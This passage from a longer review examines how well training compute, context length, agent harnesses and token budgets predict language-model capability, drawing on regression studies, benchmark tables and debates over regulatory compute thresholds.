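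Heim and Koessler's point that less compute means a weaker model depends on training methods staying the same, and the critics expect developers to change them. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that regulators allow for developers using up to about ten times less compute when they build on an existing model. On that figure, a student model trained with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a fifth of the EU's threshold, could match a model that would need 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice the threshold, to train from scratch. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, a law firm's note, doubts that staying under the threshold this way would work in the EU, since regulators can also classify a model by its benchmark results. That is a fair answer, but it relies on demonstrated performance to correct the resource figure.

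More detailed rules can create new loopholes. Hooker notes that a developer could avoid the lower biological threshold in Biden's order by keeping biological data just under half of the total. Under the EU guidelines, a company could apparently reduce its count by publishing its synthetic data. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) adds that developers could claim to have spread their compute across several models, or that much of it contributed little to the final one. Even Erben and colleagues, who support thresholds, accept that each new definition creates an incentive to follow its wording while avoiding its purpose.

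Developers have good commercial reasons to do some of these things anyway. A distilled model, for example, is faster and cheaper to run. The compute figure can therefore become a poor indicator of capability even if nobody is trying to avoid regulation, and a regulator would find it hard to distinguish commercial motives from avoidance.

### The reply from supporters of compute

Supporters can accept most of this and still defend compute as a filter. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* concedes that smaller models sometimes beat larger ones, but argues that the leading language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute. If so, new dangers would probably appear first in the largest training runs. Erben and colleagues want to use compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and they recommend raising the EU threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP to do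 so. They also observe that the industry has tended to use efficiency gains to build larger models rather than to spend less.

Transformer's claim looks too strong after GPT-5. Epoch AI says that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. Over the same period, the largest training runs were growing about fivefold a year, which would make them roughly 56 times larger by the end. Some of the biggest models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, did not clearly outperform competitors that used less compute. But the best models were still expensive to train by ordinary standards. A compute threshold set well below both GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 would select both for testing, even though ranking them by compute puts them in the wrong order.

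The Epoch AI and Google DeepMind writers largely accept this reply. They expect the most advanced capabilities to keep appearing "at the top of compute spend", and they suggest using compute to decide which models deserve scrutiny rather than to predict exactly how capable each one is. Reasoning training was growing roughly tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training, and they worry that if uncounted work grows as well, compute could eventually become unreliable even for finding the leading models.

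Hooker acknowledges that adding compute has been the most dependable way to improve models, but she would keep FLOP only as one part of an index that also includes tests for specific risks and a measure of general performance. Regulators would then examine roughly the top 5–10% of models each year. Cohere proposes something similar, based on regularly updated benchmarks, and says that compute thresholds are not "entirely without merit". Neither would ignore resources completely, which the governor's wording seems to allow.

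### Where the two views disagree

Heim and Koessler call the argument over whether capability thresholds are better than compute thresholds "misguided", because regulators can use both. That answer may be enough for regulators, who can filter models by compute and then test their capabilities. It does not help someone who has only a resource figure and wants to know how much to trust it.

The case depends largely on how much performance varies among models with equal resources. Hooker's examples show that a small model can outperform a large one, but a few such cases are compatible with a strong overall correlation between size and performance. To find out whether they are exceptions, researchers have to compare many models with similar compute and measure the spread in their scores.

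The effect of configuration is also disputed. Tools can improve a model without changing its training compute, as critics say, but if the same tools added 10 points to every model, the ranking would stay the same and only the predicted scores would be too low. Compute would become a poor guide if tools helped some models far more than others, or if a weak model with a good harness regularly beat a strong model with a bad one.

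Both sides also argue mainly from benchmarks, which leaves open whether their findings carry over to real work. Hooker's case against size rests on a public leaderboard, and the case for reasoning training rests on science and mathematics questions. A rise from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond shows only that compute failed to predict scores on that test. If the o1 model turned out to be only slightly more useful to working scientists, compute would have predicted its usefulness to them better than its test score.

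Tests may not predict what a system can do any better than resource figures. Goodhart's law applies to benchmark scores as much as to FLOP, and a developer whose treatment depends on a benchmark has a strong incentive to train for it. The European Commission expects outside evaluators to use inconsistent methods at first, because the field is still developing. A test result is firm evidence that a system did something once, in one configuration. A hospital or a regulator needs to know what the system will do on tasks that were not in the test, so demonstrated performance should replace the resource figure only if it predicts that more accurately.

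## How much of test scores training compute explains

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) collected test scores and compute figures for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Training compute explained 32% of the variation in scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that covers many academic subjects. Yet they attribute 80–90% of the performance of frontier models, the best of their time, to compute.

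### The regression behind the figures

Mertens and colleagues fitted this equation to the data:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀(c) + δ + ν + ε

Here y is a model's score as a fraction, corrected for lucky guesses, and c is its training compute, calculated as 6 × N × D. The term δ depends on which of three periods the model came out in, so it captures progress shared across the field. The term ν depends on the developer and captures the "secret sauce" of the title, such as better data or fine-tuning methods. The remainder, ε, is specific to the individual model.

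The left-hand side is the log-odds of the score, which is 0 for a score of 50%, 1 for 73% and −1 for 27%. Log-odds stretch the scale near 0% and 100%, so the same change in log-odds moves a score less there than near 50%. The estimate of β was 0.79, so ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds. That would raise a score of 50% to 69%, or a score of 90% to 95%.

We can use the same number to express other advantages as increases in compute. Shared progress between the first and last periods added 0.69 log-odds, about as much as a 7.5-fold increase in compute. Microsoft used compute about 60 times as efficiently as the small developers in the data, and DeepSeek used it 2.3 times as efficiently. Some of these advantages probably come from computation that the formula leaves out, since Mertens and colleagues list teacher models as a possible part of a developer's "secret sauce".

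Dividing up the explained variation is harder because the factors overlap. If developers with better techniques also tend to train larger models, an analyst could credit the same high scores to either. A Shapley decomposition adds the factors to the regression in every possible order and averages what each one contributes. For example, if compute and developer were the only two factors, and compute explained 50% of the variation when added first but only another 30 percentage points when added after developer, its Shapley share would be the average, 40%.

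By this method, compute explains 32% of the variation in test scores, developers 14% and shared progress about 7%. The remaining 47% is variation between individual models that none of the three factors explains.

The result depends heavily on which models are in the data. Most came from the Open LLM Leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, where 770 models shared 211 base models. Mertens and colleagues usually gave a fine-tuned version the same number of training tokens as its base model, so compute could not explain why one version of a base model beat another. When they looked only at 122 models from ten major developers, compute's share rose to 45%.

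### Why compute matters more at the frontier

The 32% describes how scores vary across all 809 models, while the 80–90% comes from only two, the best model in the first period (Llama 2 70B) and the best in the last (GPT-4.5). For each of the two, Mertens and colleagues added up the contributions of compute, shared progress, the developer and the individual model, then calculated compute's share of the total. It was 77% for Llama 2 70B and 88% for GPT-4.5.

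The comparison between the two models is easier to follow. GPT-4.5 scored 85% and Llama 2 70B scored 30%, a difference of 2.5 log-odds, which breaks down as follows:

| Source of the difference | Contribution in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More training compute | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 |
| Individual model | −1.3 |
| Total (the parts do not add up exactly because of rounding) | +2.5 |

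GPT-4.5 used an estimated 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B, or about 3.7 tenfold increases. At 0.79 log-odds per tenfold increase, that predicts a gain of about 2.9 log-odds, more than the whole improvement. Better methods also mattered, but the 7.5-fold gain from shared progress is small compared with the 5,000-fold increase in compute. Many of the 809 models differ much less in compute, so other factors decide which of them scores higher. Compute can therefore explain most of the rise in the best score but only a third of the variation among models in general.

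The negative figure for the individual model means that GPT-4.5 did worse for its compute, relative to its developer's usual results, than Llama 2 70B did. This is consistent with the fact that OpenAI later built a better model, GPT-5, with less training compute.

MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026), a short summary from the research group behind the study, describes 80 to 90 percent of frontier performance as "explained by scale alone". These percentages come from a breakdown of two models' scores, though a reader could easily mistake them for an R² among leading models, which would mean that compute ranked those models very well. The percentages depend on where the count of compute begins, because a logarithm has no natural zero. The published coefficients reproduce both percentages if the count begins at about 10¹⁸ FLOP, but starting at 10²¹ would change them to about 62% and 84%. The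 2.9 log-odds in the table does not depend on the starting point, since it measures a difference between two models.

However, this result depends on the compute estimates. OpenAI has not published a figure for GPT-4.5, and the study uses about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is 40 times the threshold in California's law. If the true figure were ten times lower and β stayed the same, compute would contribute about 2.1 log-odds instead of 2.9, which would no longer be enough to explain the whole improvement.

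Mertens and colleagues also left out ten reasoning models, including o1, because they had no data on how much compute these models used while answering. Adding them hardly changed the 32%, but it made progress at the frontier appear less dependent on compute. The data end in March 2025, so the 80–90% applies to a period when developers still got most of their improvement from larger pre-training runs.

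### Models with the same compute

Even after the regression accounts for compute, developer and period, models from the major developers differ widely in efficiency. A model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would need 41 times more compute to match the score of a model at the 90th percentile.

The base-10 logarithm of 41 is about 1.61, and multiplying it by 0.79 gives a gap of 1.27 log-odds between the two models' scores. If the scores are equally far on either side of 50%, they are about 35% and 65% (log-odds of −0.64 and +0.64). A fifth of the models lie outside this range. On the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, the efficiency gap grows from 41-fold to 186-fold.

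Some of the difference between models may come from how well their training prepared them for the test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, examined 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. Models trained after November 2023 beat older ones with the same compute by 7 points on MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro, and by 19 points on GSM8K, a set of multi-step mathematics problems. The researchers suspected that developers had started training models on more material resembling the tests, such as question-and-answer exercises, though not necessarily on the test questions themselves.

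The researchers checked this by giving every model the same extra training before testing it. The training used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' advantage shrank to half a point on each test. The researchers then gave the extra training only to older models, which raised their scores by about 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K and roughly recreated the original gap.

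Another experiment suggests that the newer models had not simply memorised answers. They had no clear advantage on two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, in their usual format, where evaluators check which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the prompt. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote the same questions in MMLU's format, with all the options listed, the newer models outperformed the older ones, apparently because they had become better at multiple-choice tests.

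This partly supports using compute as a measure, because if one model beats another of the same size only because it was trained more for the test, the compute figures may reflect their general abilities better than the scores do. But a developer's choice of training material can also make a model better at real work, and compute figures leave out that improvement too.

Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, measured how much a description of the training data and model design improves predictions of test scores. Using information on 92 open base models, they trained one predictor on only model size and number of training tokens, and another on those plus the data and design details. They tested both on models that weren't used to train the predictors. The table gives the average error of each in percentage points, and the error from always guessing the median score.

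| Benchmark | Guessing the median | Size and training tokens | With data and design details |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (with five worked examples) | 12.3 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| GSM8K | 15.7 | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 11.8 | 8.1 | 6.9 |
| Lambada (predicting a missing word) | 16.9 | 9.5 | 6.9 |

Model size and training tokens, the two inputs to the compute formula, cut the prediction error by two-thirds on MMLU but by less than a third on HumanEval, a programming test. One reason is that programming performance depends heavily on the proportion of code in the training data. Models trained on more than about 20–25% code did better on HumanEval but worse on several language tests. Compute figures count tokens of code and ordinary text equally, so they cannot reflect this trade-off.

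These errors probably understate how hard it is to predict a finished product's score. Liu and colleagues excluded post-trained models, and their data include few models with more than 50 billion parameters.

### How the range of models changes the answer

To see how large the effect of range restriction can be, suppose that ten times the compute adds 0.8 log-odds, close to the estimate from the 809 models, and that models with equal compute have a standard deviation of 0.5 log-odds around the trend. The standard deviation is also realistic, because a gap of 1.27 between the 10th and 90th percentiles of a bell-shaped distribution implies a value of about 0.5.

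If the training compute of a group of models has a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, many of the models differ in compute tenfold or more. Compute then contributes (0.8 × 1)² = 0.64 to the variance of the scores and everything else contributes 0.5² = 0.25, so compute explains 0.64 / 0.89, or about 72%, of the variance.

In a group whose compute has a standard deviation of 0.2 orders of magnitude, most models are within a factor of 1.6 of the average. Compute contributes (0.8 × 0.2)² = 0.0256 to the variance in scores, while everything else still contributes 0.25. Compute now explains 0.0256 / 0.2756, or about 9%, even though a tenfold increase in compute raises scores by as much as before.

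Under the same assumptions, a model with twice the compute of another has a 63% chance of scoring higher. The chance rises to 87% with ten times the compute and 99% with a hundred times. Compute is therefore a reliable guide to which model will score higher across the wide gaps that a regulator's filter deals with, but it is only slightly better than a coin toss for a buyer choosing between two models whose compute differs by a factor of two.

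The real data are less favourable to compute than this example. In the 809-model study, a model at the 95th percentile of compute used 1,321 times as much as one at the 5th, which implies a standard deviation of nearly one order of magnitude. Yet compute explained 32% of the variation rather than the example's 72%. The main reason is that the example's 0.5 covers only the differences that remain among major developers' models after the regression accounts for developer and period. Someone who knows only a model's compute also faces the variation due to those two factors, and the more variable results of small developers.

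Compute predicts scores much better across a more uniform set of models. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues studied 56 base models spanning roughly four orders of magnitude in compute. A simple formula using compute and release date explained 94% of the variation in MMLU scores and 90% in GSM8K scores. Once every model had received the same extra training, the formula explained 99% on MMLU and 96% on GSM8K. Compute can evidently predict scores very well when its range is wide and the models were prepared similarly, but buyers rarely choose from such a group.

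Extra compute also seems to raise scores less among large models. Mertens and colleagues split the major developers' 122 models at the median for training compute. In the lower half, a tenfold increase in compute added 1.10 log-odds, enough to lift a score from 50% to 75%. In the upper half, it added 0.47, enough to lift a score from 50% to 61%. With only 61 models in each half, the exact figures are uncertain. But if the 0.47 estimate is right, a large model with twice the compute of another has only a 58% chance of scoring higher, assuming the same standard deviation of 0.5.

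Other estimates of the trend are also steep. Epoch AI found that scores on GPQA Diamond, the set of difficult science questions, rose by about 12 points with each tenfold increase in compute above 10²⁴ FLOP. Below that level, most models did little better than guessing. A more recent paper, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), uses Epoch AI's work to estimate how Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, responds to compute. The estimate works out to about 15 points per tenfold increase, but it assumes that better algorithms help equally at every scale. Neither figure measures how closely individual models follow the trend. On the GPQA Diamond trend, doubling compute would add only 3.6 points, which a difference in training data or fine-tuning could easily cancel out.

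### Predicting a ceiling

Predicting the best score achievable with a given amount of compute avoids some of these problems. Zhang and colleagues estimated capability boundaries, the scores that 98% of models with a given amount of compute should not exceed, and tested whether they still held for newer models. They divided models from the Open LLM Leaderboard into four periods, the last ending in March 2025, then fitted the boundaries to one period and checked them against the next.

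On four of the six benchmarks (MMLU-Pro, GPQA and two reasoning tests, BBH and MUSR), the share of newer models at or below the line was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. This means that at most 4% of newer models beat a line that 2% should have beaten. The result is useful but less impressive than it sounds, because the share cannot go above 100%, so a line that is too high can never miss the target by more than 2 points.

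Each check also looked only three months ahead, and only at amounts of compute that appeared in both periods. The checks therefore do not establish that the curve could predict the ceiling for a model larger than any before it. Zhang and colleagues ran a longer check on about 2,400 more models released between April 2024 and March 2026. The boundaries from the leaderboard generally stayed above the best new scores, except in mathematics.

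In mathematics the boundary kept moving up, mostly among models with a lot of compute. In a related estimate based on parameters instead of compute, the attainable score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end on the hardest MATH problems, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Some of this may reflect longer training runs. Even so, a boundary for mathematics estimated early in the period would soon have been far too low. On MMLU-Pro, larger models kept a clear advantage.

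Zhang and colleagues also compared their curve with a flat line that ignores compute and predicts the same ceiling for every model. Calibration error is the gap between the intended 98% and the actual share of models under the predicted ceiling. On newer models, it averaged 3.6 percentage points for the flat line and 2.2 for the curve, so using compute reduced the error by only 1.4 points.

Calibration error is a poor test of a ceiling, so that small gain is not good evidence that compute hardly matters. A useless ceiling of 100% for every model would have a calibration error of just 2%, slightly better than the curve's, because every score would fall under it. A ceiling also has to be reasonably close to the scores below it. Zhang and colleagues measured this with pinball loss, the penalty they used to fit the curve, which counts the distance between the line and each score. Including compute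 reduced the loss by about a fifth, from 0.0062 to 0.0049. The 100% ceiling would have a loss of about 0.012 if the average score were 40%.

A fifth is a modest improvement, and it applies to an upper limit on scores, not a typical one. Compute also gives little information about a model's particular strengths. When Zhang and colleagues reduced the six benchmarks to three underlying factors, which together captured about 95% of the variation in scores, only the first factor rose clearly with compute. That factor probably represents something like general ability, so two models with the same compute could still have quite different strengths.

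### Predicting a particular task

Developers often want to forecast how well a large model will do on a task before they pay to train it. They usually predict the model's loss from its compute, then its score from its loss. Scaling laws are fairly reliable for the first step. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) examined the second step in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*.

In a reanalysis of 46 tasks from an earlier study, scores followed a smooth curve that could be extended to larger models on only 18 tasks (39%). On the other 28, scores fell as loss improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, or varied so much that no trend was visible. The tasks came from well-known benchmarks.

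The text used to measure loss could even reverse a comparison. When researchers measured loss on ordinary web pages, models trained on one collection of web text appeared to improve faster on CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, than models trained on another. The order reversed when they measured loss on computer code.

Small changes to the experiment also affected the results. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that appeared in two studies, and three of them showed different trends in each. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in the other, which used a different number of answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed a trend in one study but seemed to have none in the other, because that study's models covered too narrow a range of losses. This is another case of range restriction.

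The 39% is the share of tasks in one set of experiments that followed a predictable curve. It does not mean that compute predicts 39% of test scores, or that compute ratings fail 61% of the time. Lourie and colleagues accept that better methods of measuring and fitting could make more tasks predictable.

Later work offers some support for that. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review of this research, reports that loss corresponds to capability when the training data stay the same, even if the model's size or design changes. That helps a developer scaling up a single recipe, but it is less useful for comparing products from different companies, which train on different data. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites evidence that models with nearly identical loss can perform quite differently, and notes that researchers had not tested the earlier forecasting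 methods on hard reasoning tasks such as graduate-level science and olympiad programming.

Average scores are easier to predict than scores on single tasks. According to *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), scores averaged over many subjects tend to rise smoothly with scale, while scores on individual tasks may rise, level off or fall. The paper describes a neural network that predicts a model's accuracy on a task from changes in the model's loss on individual tokens, instead of from its average loss. Across 66 tasks, the network did 44% better than the usual S-shaped scaling laws. The gain came from information about the model's performance during training, which a compute figure does not include.

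### The missing figures for the newest models

The most advanced models often have no public compute figure to compare with their results. This problem is worst for measures that are closer to real work than multiple-choice questions. One such measure is the time horizon from METR, an organisation that tests AI agents. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long a skilled person would need.

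The 2025 forum post *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* informally compared METR's time-horizon results with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. Ten times the compute was associated with tasks about five times as long. On that trend, a hundredfold increase would take a model from one-hour tasks to tasks of about a day. But later models usually have both more compute and better training methods, and the comparison cannot separate their effects.

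Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, checked how many models allow this comparison at all. He selected 62 systems and recorded what the public knew about each by 12 August 2026:

| Public information | Closed systems | Open-weight systems |
|---|---|---|
| Compute estimate and METR time horizon | 7 | 0 |
| Compute estimate only | 1 | 35 |
| METR time horizon only | 19 | 0 |

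Open-weight systems are those whose parameters anyone can download. Only 7 of the 62 systems had both figures. None of the sample's closed systems released in 2026 had a compute estimate.

Seven systems are far too few to measure how well compute predicts time horizons. If the correlation among them were 0.8, for example, the standard 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.12 to 0.97, so compute might explain anywhere from 1% to 94% of the variation. The interval also assumes that the seven are a random sample, but they come from a limited period and a few developers.

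Whether a model's training compute is public depends on the company, the date and whether the model is open, all of which may also be related to how capable the model is. Costa therefore warns against treating the missing figures as random. A regression on the models with known compute could describe open models well and still be wrong about closed ones, even with more data of the same kind.

The tests also change. Costa compared seven systems' results on the old and new versions of METR's time-horizon measure and estimated that two models whose time horizons differed tenfold on the old version would differ about sixteenfold on the new one. An analyst who combined results from the two versions without adjusting for this could attribute to compute an improvement that came from the change of test.

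Costa's audit is a single-author preprint. He stresses that his selection is not a complete list of models, so the proportions might differ in another sample. The audit covers only public information. Developers know how much compute they used, and the European Commission receives estimates for models above its threshold, so either could compare compute with performance for the newest closed models. Independent researchers cannot do this until companies publish the figures.

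## Whether specifications and configurations predict results

Companies that keep a model's training compute secret usually still advertise its context window, tools and levels of "reasoning effort", and some sell systems that run several agents together. Researchers can isolate the effects of these specifications more easily than the effects of training compute, because they can change one setting while using the same model.

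### Advertised and effective context length

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an advertised context length as an input limit. Within that limit, a model can begin to fail at different lengths depending on whether it has to find a fact, combine many facts or reason through several steps. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) therefore defines effective context length as the longest input at which a model reaches a set level of reliability on a defined kind of work.

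Developers first tested long contexts by hiding a "needle", such as a particular number, in a "haystack" of irrelevant text and asking the model to find it. The 2024 benchmark RULER added harder tasks, such as question answering. It counts a context length as effective if the model scores higher at that length than Llama-2-7B, a small open model, does at 4,000 tokens. *AI-native Memory* (2024) reports that GPT-4 and ChatGLM were both advertised as handling 128,000 tokens, but their effective lengths were 64,000 and 4,000.

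The result depends heavily on the task and the pass mark. The table uses the question-answering scores from *RULER* (2024), where Llama-2-7B scored 49.7%. The last column applies a stricter pass mark of 70%, chosen for illustration, to the same scores.

| Model | Advertised window | Score at 4,000 tokens | Score at 128,000 tokens | Effective length (beats 49.7%) | Effective length (at least 70%) |
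|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 | 1 million | 82% | 74% | 128,000 or more | 128,000 or more |
| GLM4 9B | 1 million | 75% | 64% | 128,000 or more | 16,000 |
| Yi 34B | 200,000 | 73% | 60% | 128,000 or more | 8,000 |
| GPT-4 | 128,000 | 79% | 59% | 128,000 | 16,000 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 128,000 | 77% | 48% | 64,000 | 32,000 |
| Qwen2 72B | 128,000 | 81% | 47% | 64,000 | 16,000 |

GPT-4 passed the original standard at 128,000 tokens, although its score had dropped 20 points by that length. Under the stricter pass mark, its effective length was only 16,000 tokens. Gemini 1.5 and GLM4 had the same advertised window, but Gemini stayed above 70% at every length tested, while GLM4 did so only up to 16,000 tokens. Yi had a larger window than GPT-4 but a shorter effective length at the 70% threshold.

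A model can also score low on long texts because it is weak in general. *100-LongBench* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 8B did worse than Qwen 2.5 7B on short texts but better on texts of 128,000 tokens or more. An average over all lengths would hide this reversal, so a tester needs each model's score on short texts as a baseline.

Many of these tests are too easy because the question shares words with the hidden sentence, so a model can find the answer by matching them. Another benchmark, NoLiMa, removes this shortcut by using questions that share almost no words with the hidden sentence. In an example from *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025), the hidden sentence places a character called Yuki next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is who has been to Dresden. To answer, the model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden.

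Small models do badly on NoLiMa even with fairly short inputs. In *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 37% at 4,000 tokens to 17% at 32,000, and Qwen3-4B's fell from 31% to 4%. Adjusting how Qwen2.5-7B encodes the positions of words raised its score at 32,000 tokens to 29%.

### Long contexts in the newest models

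The best models of 2026 have largely solved the problem of finding a fact in a long text. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on two other abilities. One is state tracking, such as following balls under cups through many swaps or working out what a file contains after many edits. The other is pattern learning, such as predicting a chess player's next move from a record of past games. The paper tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, and Gemini 3.5 Flash with inputs of 512,000 tokens.

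All five recalled facts almost perfectly, but their scores on the new tasks varied widely. On three of the state-tracking tasks (the cups, counting coins in piles, and following buy and sell orders in a market), the models often did no better than simple baselines such as guessing, and sometimes did worse. On pattern learning, many barely beat the baselines. Open-weight models showed the same contrast at 128,000 tokens, scoring above 90% on recall. Across the models that Yen and colleagues tested at several lengths, performance on the new tasks fell by up to 80% between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens.

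Part of that fall comes from the task itself getting harder, since a longer cup game has more swaps and one missed swap can ruin the answer. The pattern-learning results are better evidence that models struggle with long contexts, because a longer record of a player's games should make the next move easier to predict. Some models did improve at moderate lengths before getting worse.

The scores also depend on how Yen and colleagues set up the test. They told models not to solve the state-tracking tasks with code, because many real tasks are too loosely structured for that. A model that could run a short program would probably solve the cup game easily. They tested these five models on only 50 examples of each task, and the five did not include GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newer model.

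A model with a small context window can continue a long task by summarising its earlier work, a technique developers call compaction. *You don't need long context* (2026) found that leading models lost little or no accuracy on a broad range of long tasks when they kept their contexts short this way. Short contexts are also cheaper to run.

*Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) found that training models on longer context windows helped up to a point. With still longer windows, the models predicted text less well and answered fewer questions correctly from memory. The decline tended to begin when the training window was roughly 10 to 100 times longer than the test texts.

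### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with a human baseline, so it is not simply the percentage of games solved.

In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same private set of games. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness.

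The harnesses differ in what they keep from one request to the next. The Standard harness keeps only the notes Astra writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps Astra's hidden reasoning and compacts the conversation when it grows long, so Astra can build on its earlier reasoning instead of working the game out again from its notes.

The two headline scores also come from different reasoning settings, "max" for the 62.7% and "high" for the 99.9%. ARC Prize published the results for every setting:

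| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At equal effort, switching from the Standard harness to the Provider Adapter raised Astra's score by 36 to 81 points. Astra with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter easily beat Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness. The effort setting mattered a great deal in the Standard harness but hardly at all in the Provider Adapter, partly because scores near 100% have little room to rise. Even in the Standard harness, more effort did not always help, since "low" effort scored half as much as "none". The 99.9% run also cost less than the 62.7% run, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

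In July, OpenAI had reported a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping messages, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support its main point. OpenAI did not publish separate scores for the two changes, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

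Someone ranking models from several companies needs the Standard scores, including Astra's 62.7%, because all the models use the same minimal interface. Astra's 99.9% Provider Adapter score is more relevant to a customer who will use the memory features that OpenAI built for it, because it measures how well Astra plays using those features.

People often mixed results from the two harnesses. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT‑6 Astra*, cites the 99.9% score as evidence that the model has reached the benchmark's ceiling. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that many reports compared this score with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. That comparison suggests a gain of 92 points. When both models use the Standard harness, the gain is 55 points, which is still very large.

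### Choosing a harness and tools

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) found in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* that the best harness can depend on the model. They ran 21,730 tests of nine models on nine benchmarks covering programming, web browsing, science and customer service. On Online Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, Claude models did better with a harness called Browser-Use, while OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct. Comparing the two companies' models on this benchmark therefore means comparing combinations of model and harness.

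The harness also affected the cost. GPT-5 with SeeAct cost $171 to test on Online Mind2Web, and Claude Sonnet 4 with Browser-Use cost $1,577, although their accuracy differed by only two percentage points. Harnesses designed for a particular benchmark usually outperformed a general-purpose one. They did so in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers, and in 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark.

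A list of tools gives even less information than the name of a harness, because it does not show whether the model uses the tools well. On two of the benchmarks whose logs Kapoor and colleagues examined, agents had at least one failed tool call in almost every run. Agents that used tools to check their answers succeeded 13% to 87% more often, depending on the benchmark. This is only a correlation, and agents may check more often on tasks they already handle well.

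Success also depends on who controls the tools. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) cites a customer service experiment in which GPT-4.1's success rate fell by about 18 points when the simulated customer controlled some of the tools. The same actions were available in both versions, but in the harder one the agent had to talk the customer through some of them.

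### Run-time budgets

Increasing the run-time budget affects scores more consistently than adding tools, but the size of the effect varies greatly between tasks. The table gives the average gains that support McFadyen and colleagues' finding that scores can keep rising past the usual token limits. The last column gives the average gain per tenfold increase in budget, to make the benchmarks easier to compare.

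| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
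| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench gained little, but its budget rose by only about a third. Its gain per tenfold increase in budget is close to FrontierMath's, although that estimate extrapolates from a small change. HealthBench's budget rose more than 600-fold with almost no benefit. *More compute, more capability*, by researchers mostly at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), suggests that extra computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code, and helps little when feedback is weak.

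These gains partly reflect the scoring method. McFadyen and colleagues gave a model credit if any of its submissions was correct, so a larger budget could never lower a score. When they counted only the first or last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks. On HealthBench, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. In half of the runs, the models also learned whether each submission was correct, which users could tell them only if they already knew the answer. A larger budget raised scores on Humanity's Last Exam by 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. The FrontierMath result is based on only 12 problems, and the gain varied widely between models.

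In cybersecurity, the token budget can determine whether a model finishes a task. AISI estimates that The Last Ones, the simulated attack described earlier, would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. Across 289 cyber and software tasks, the minimum number of tokens any agent needed rose roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take, so a low token budget rules out the longest tasks first.

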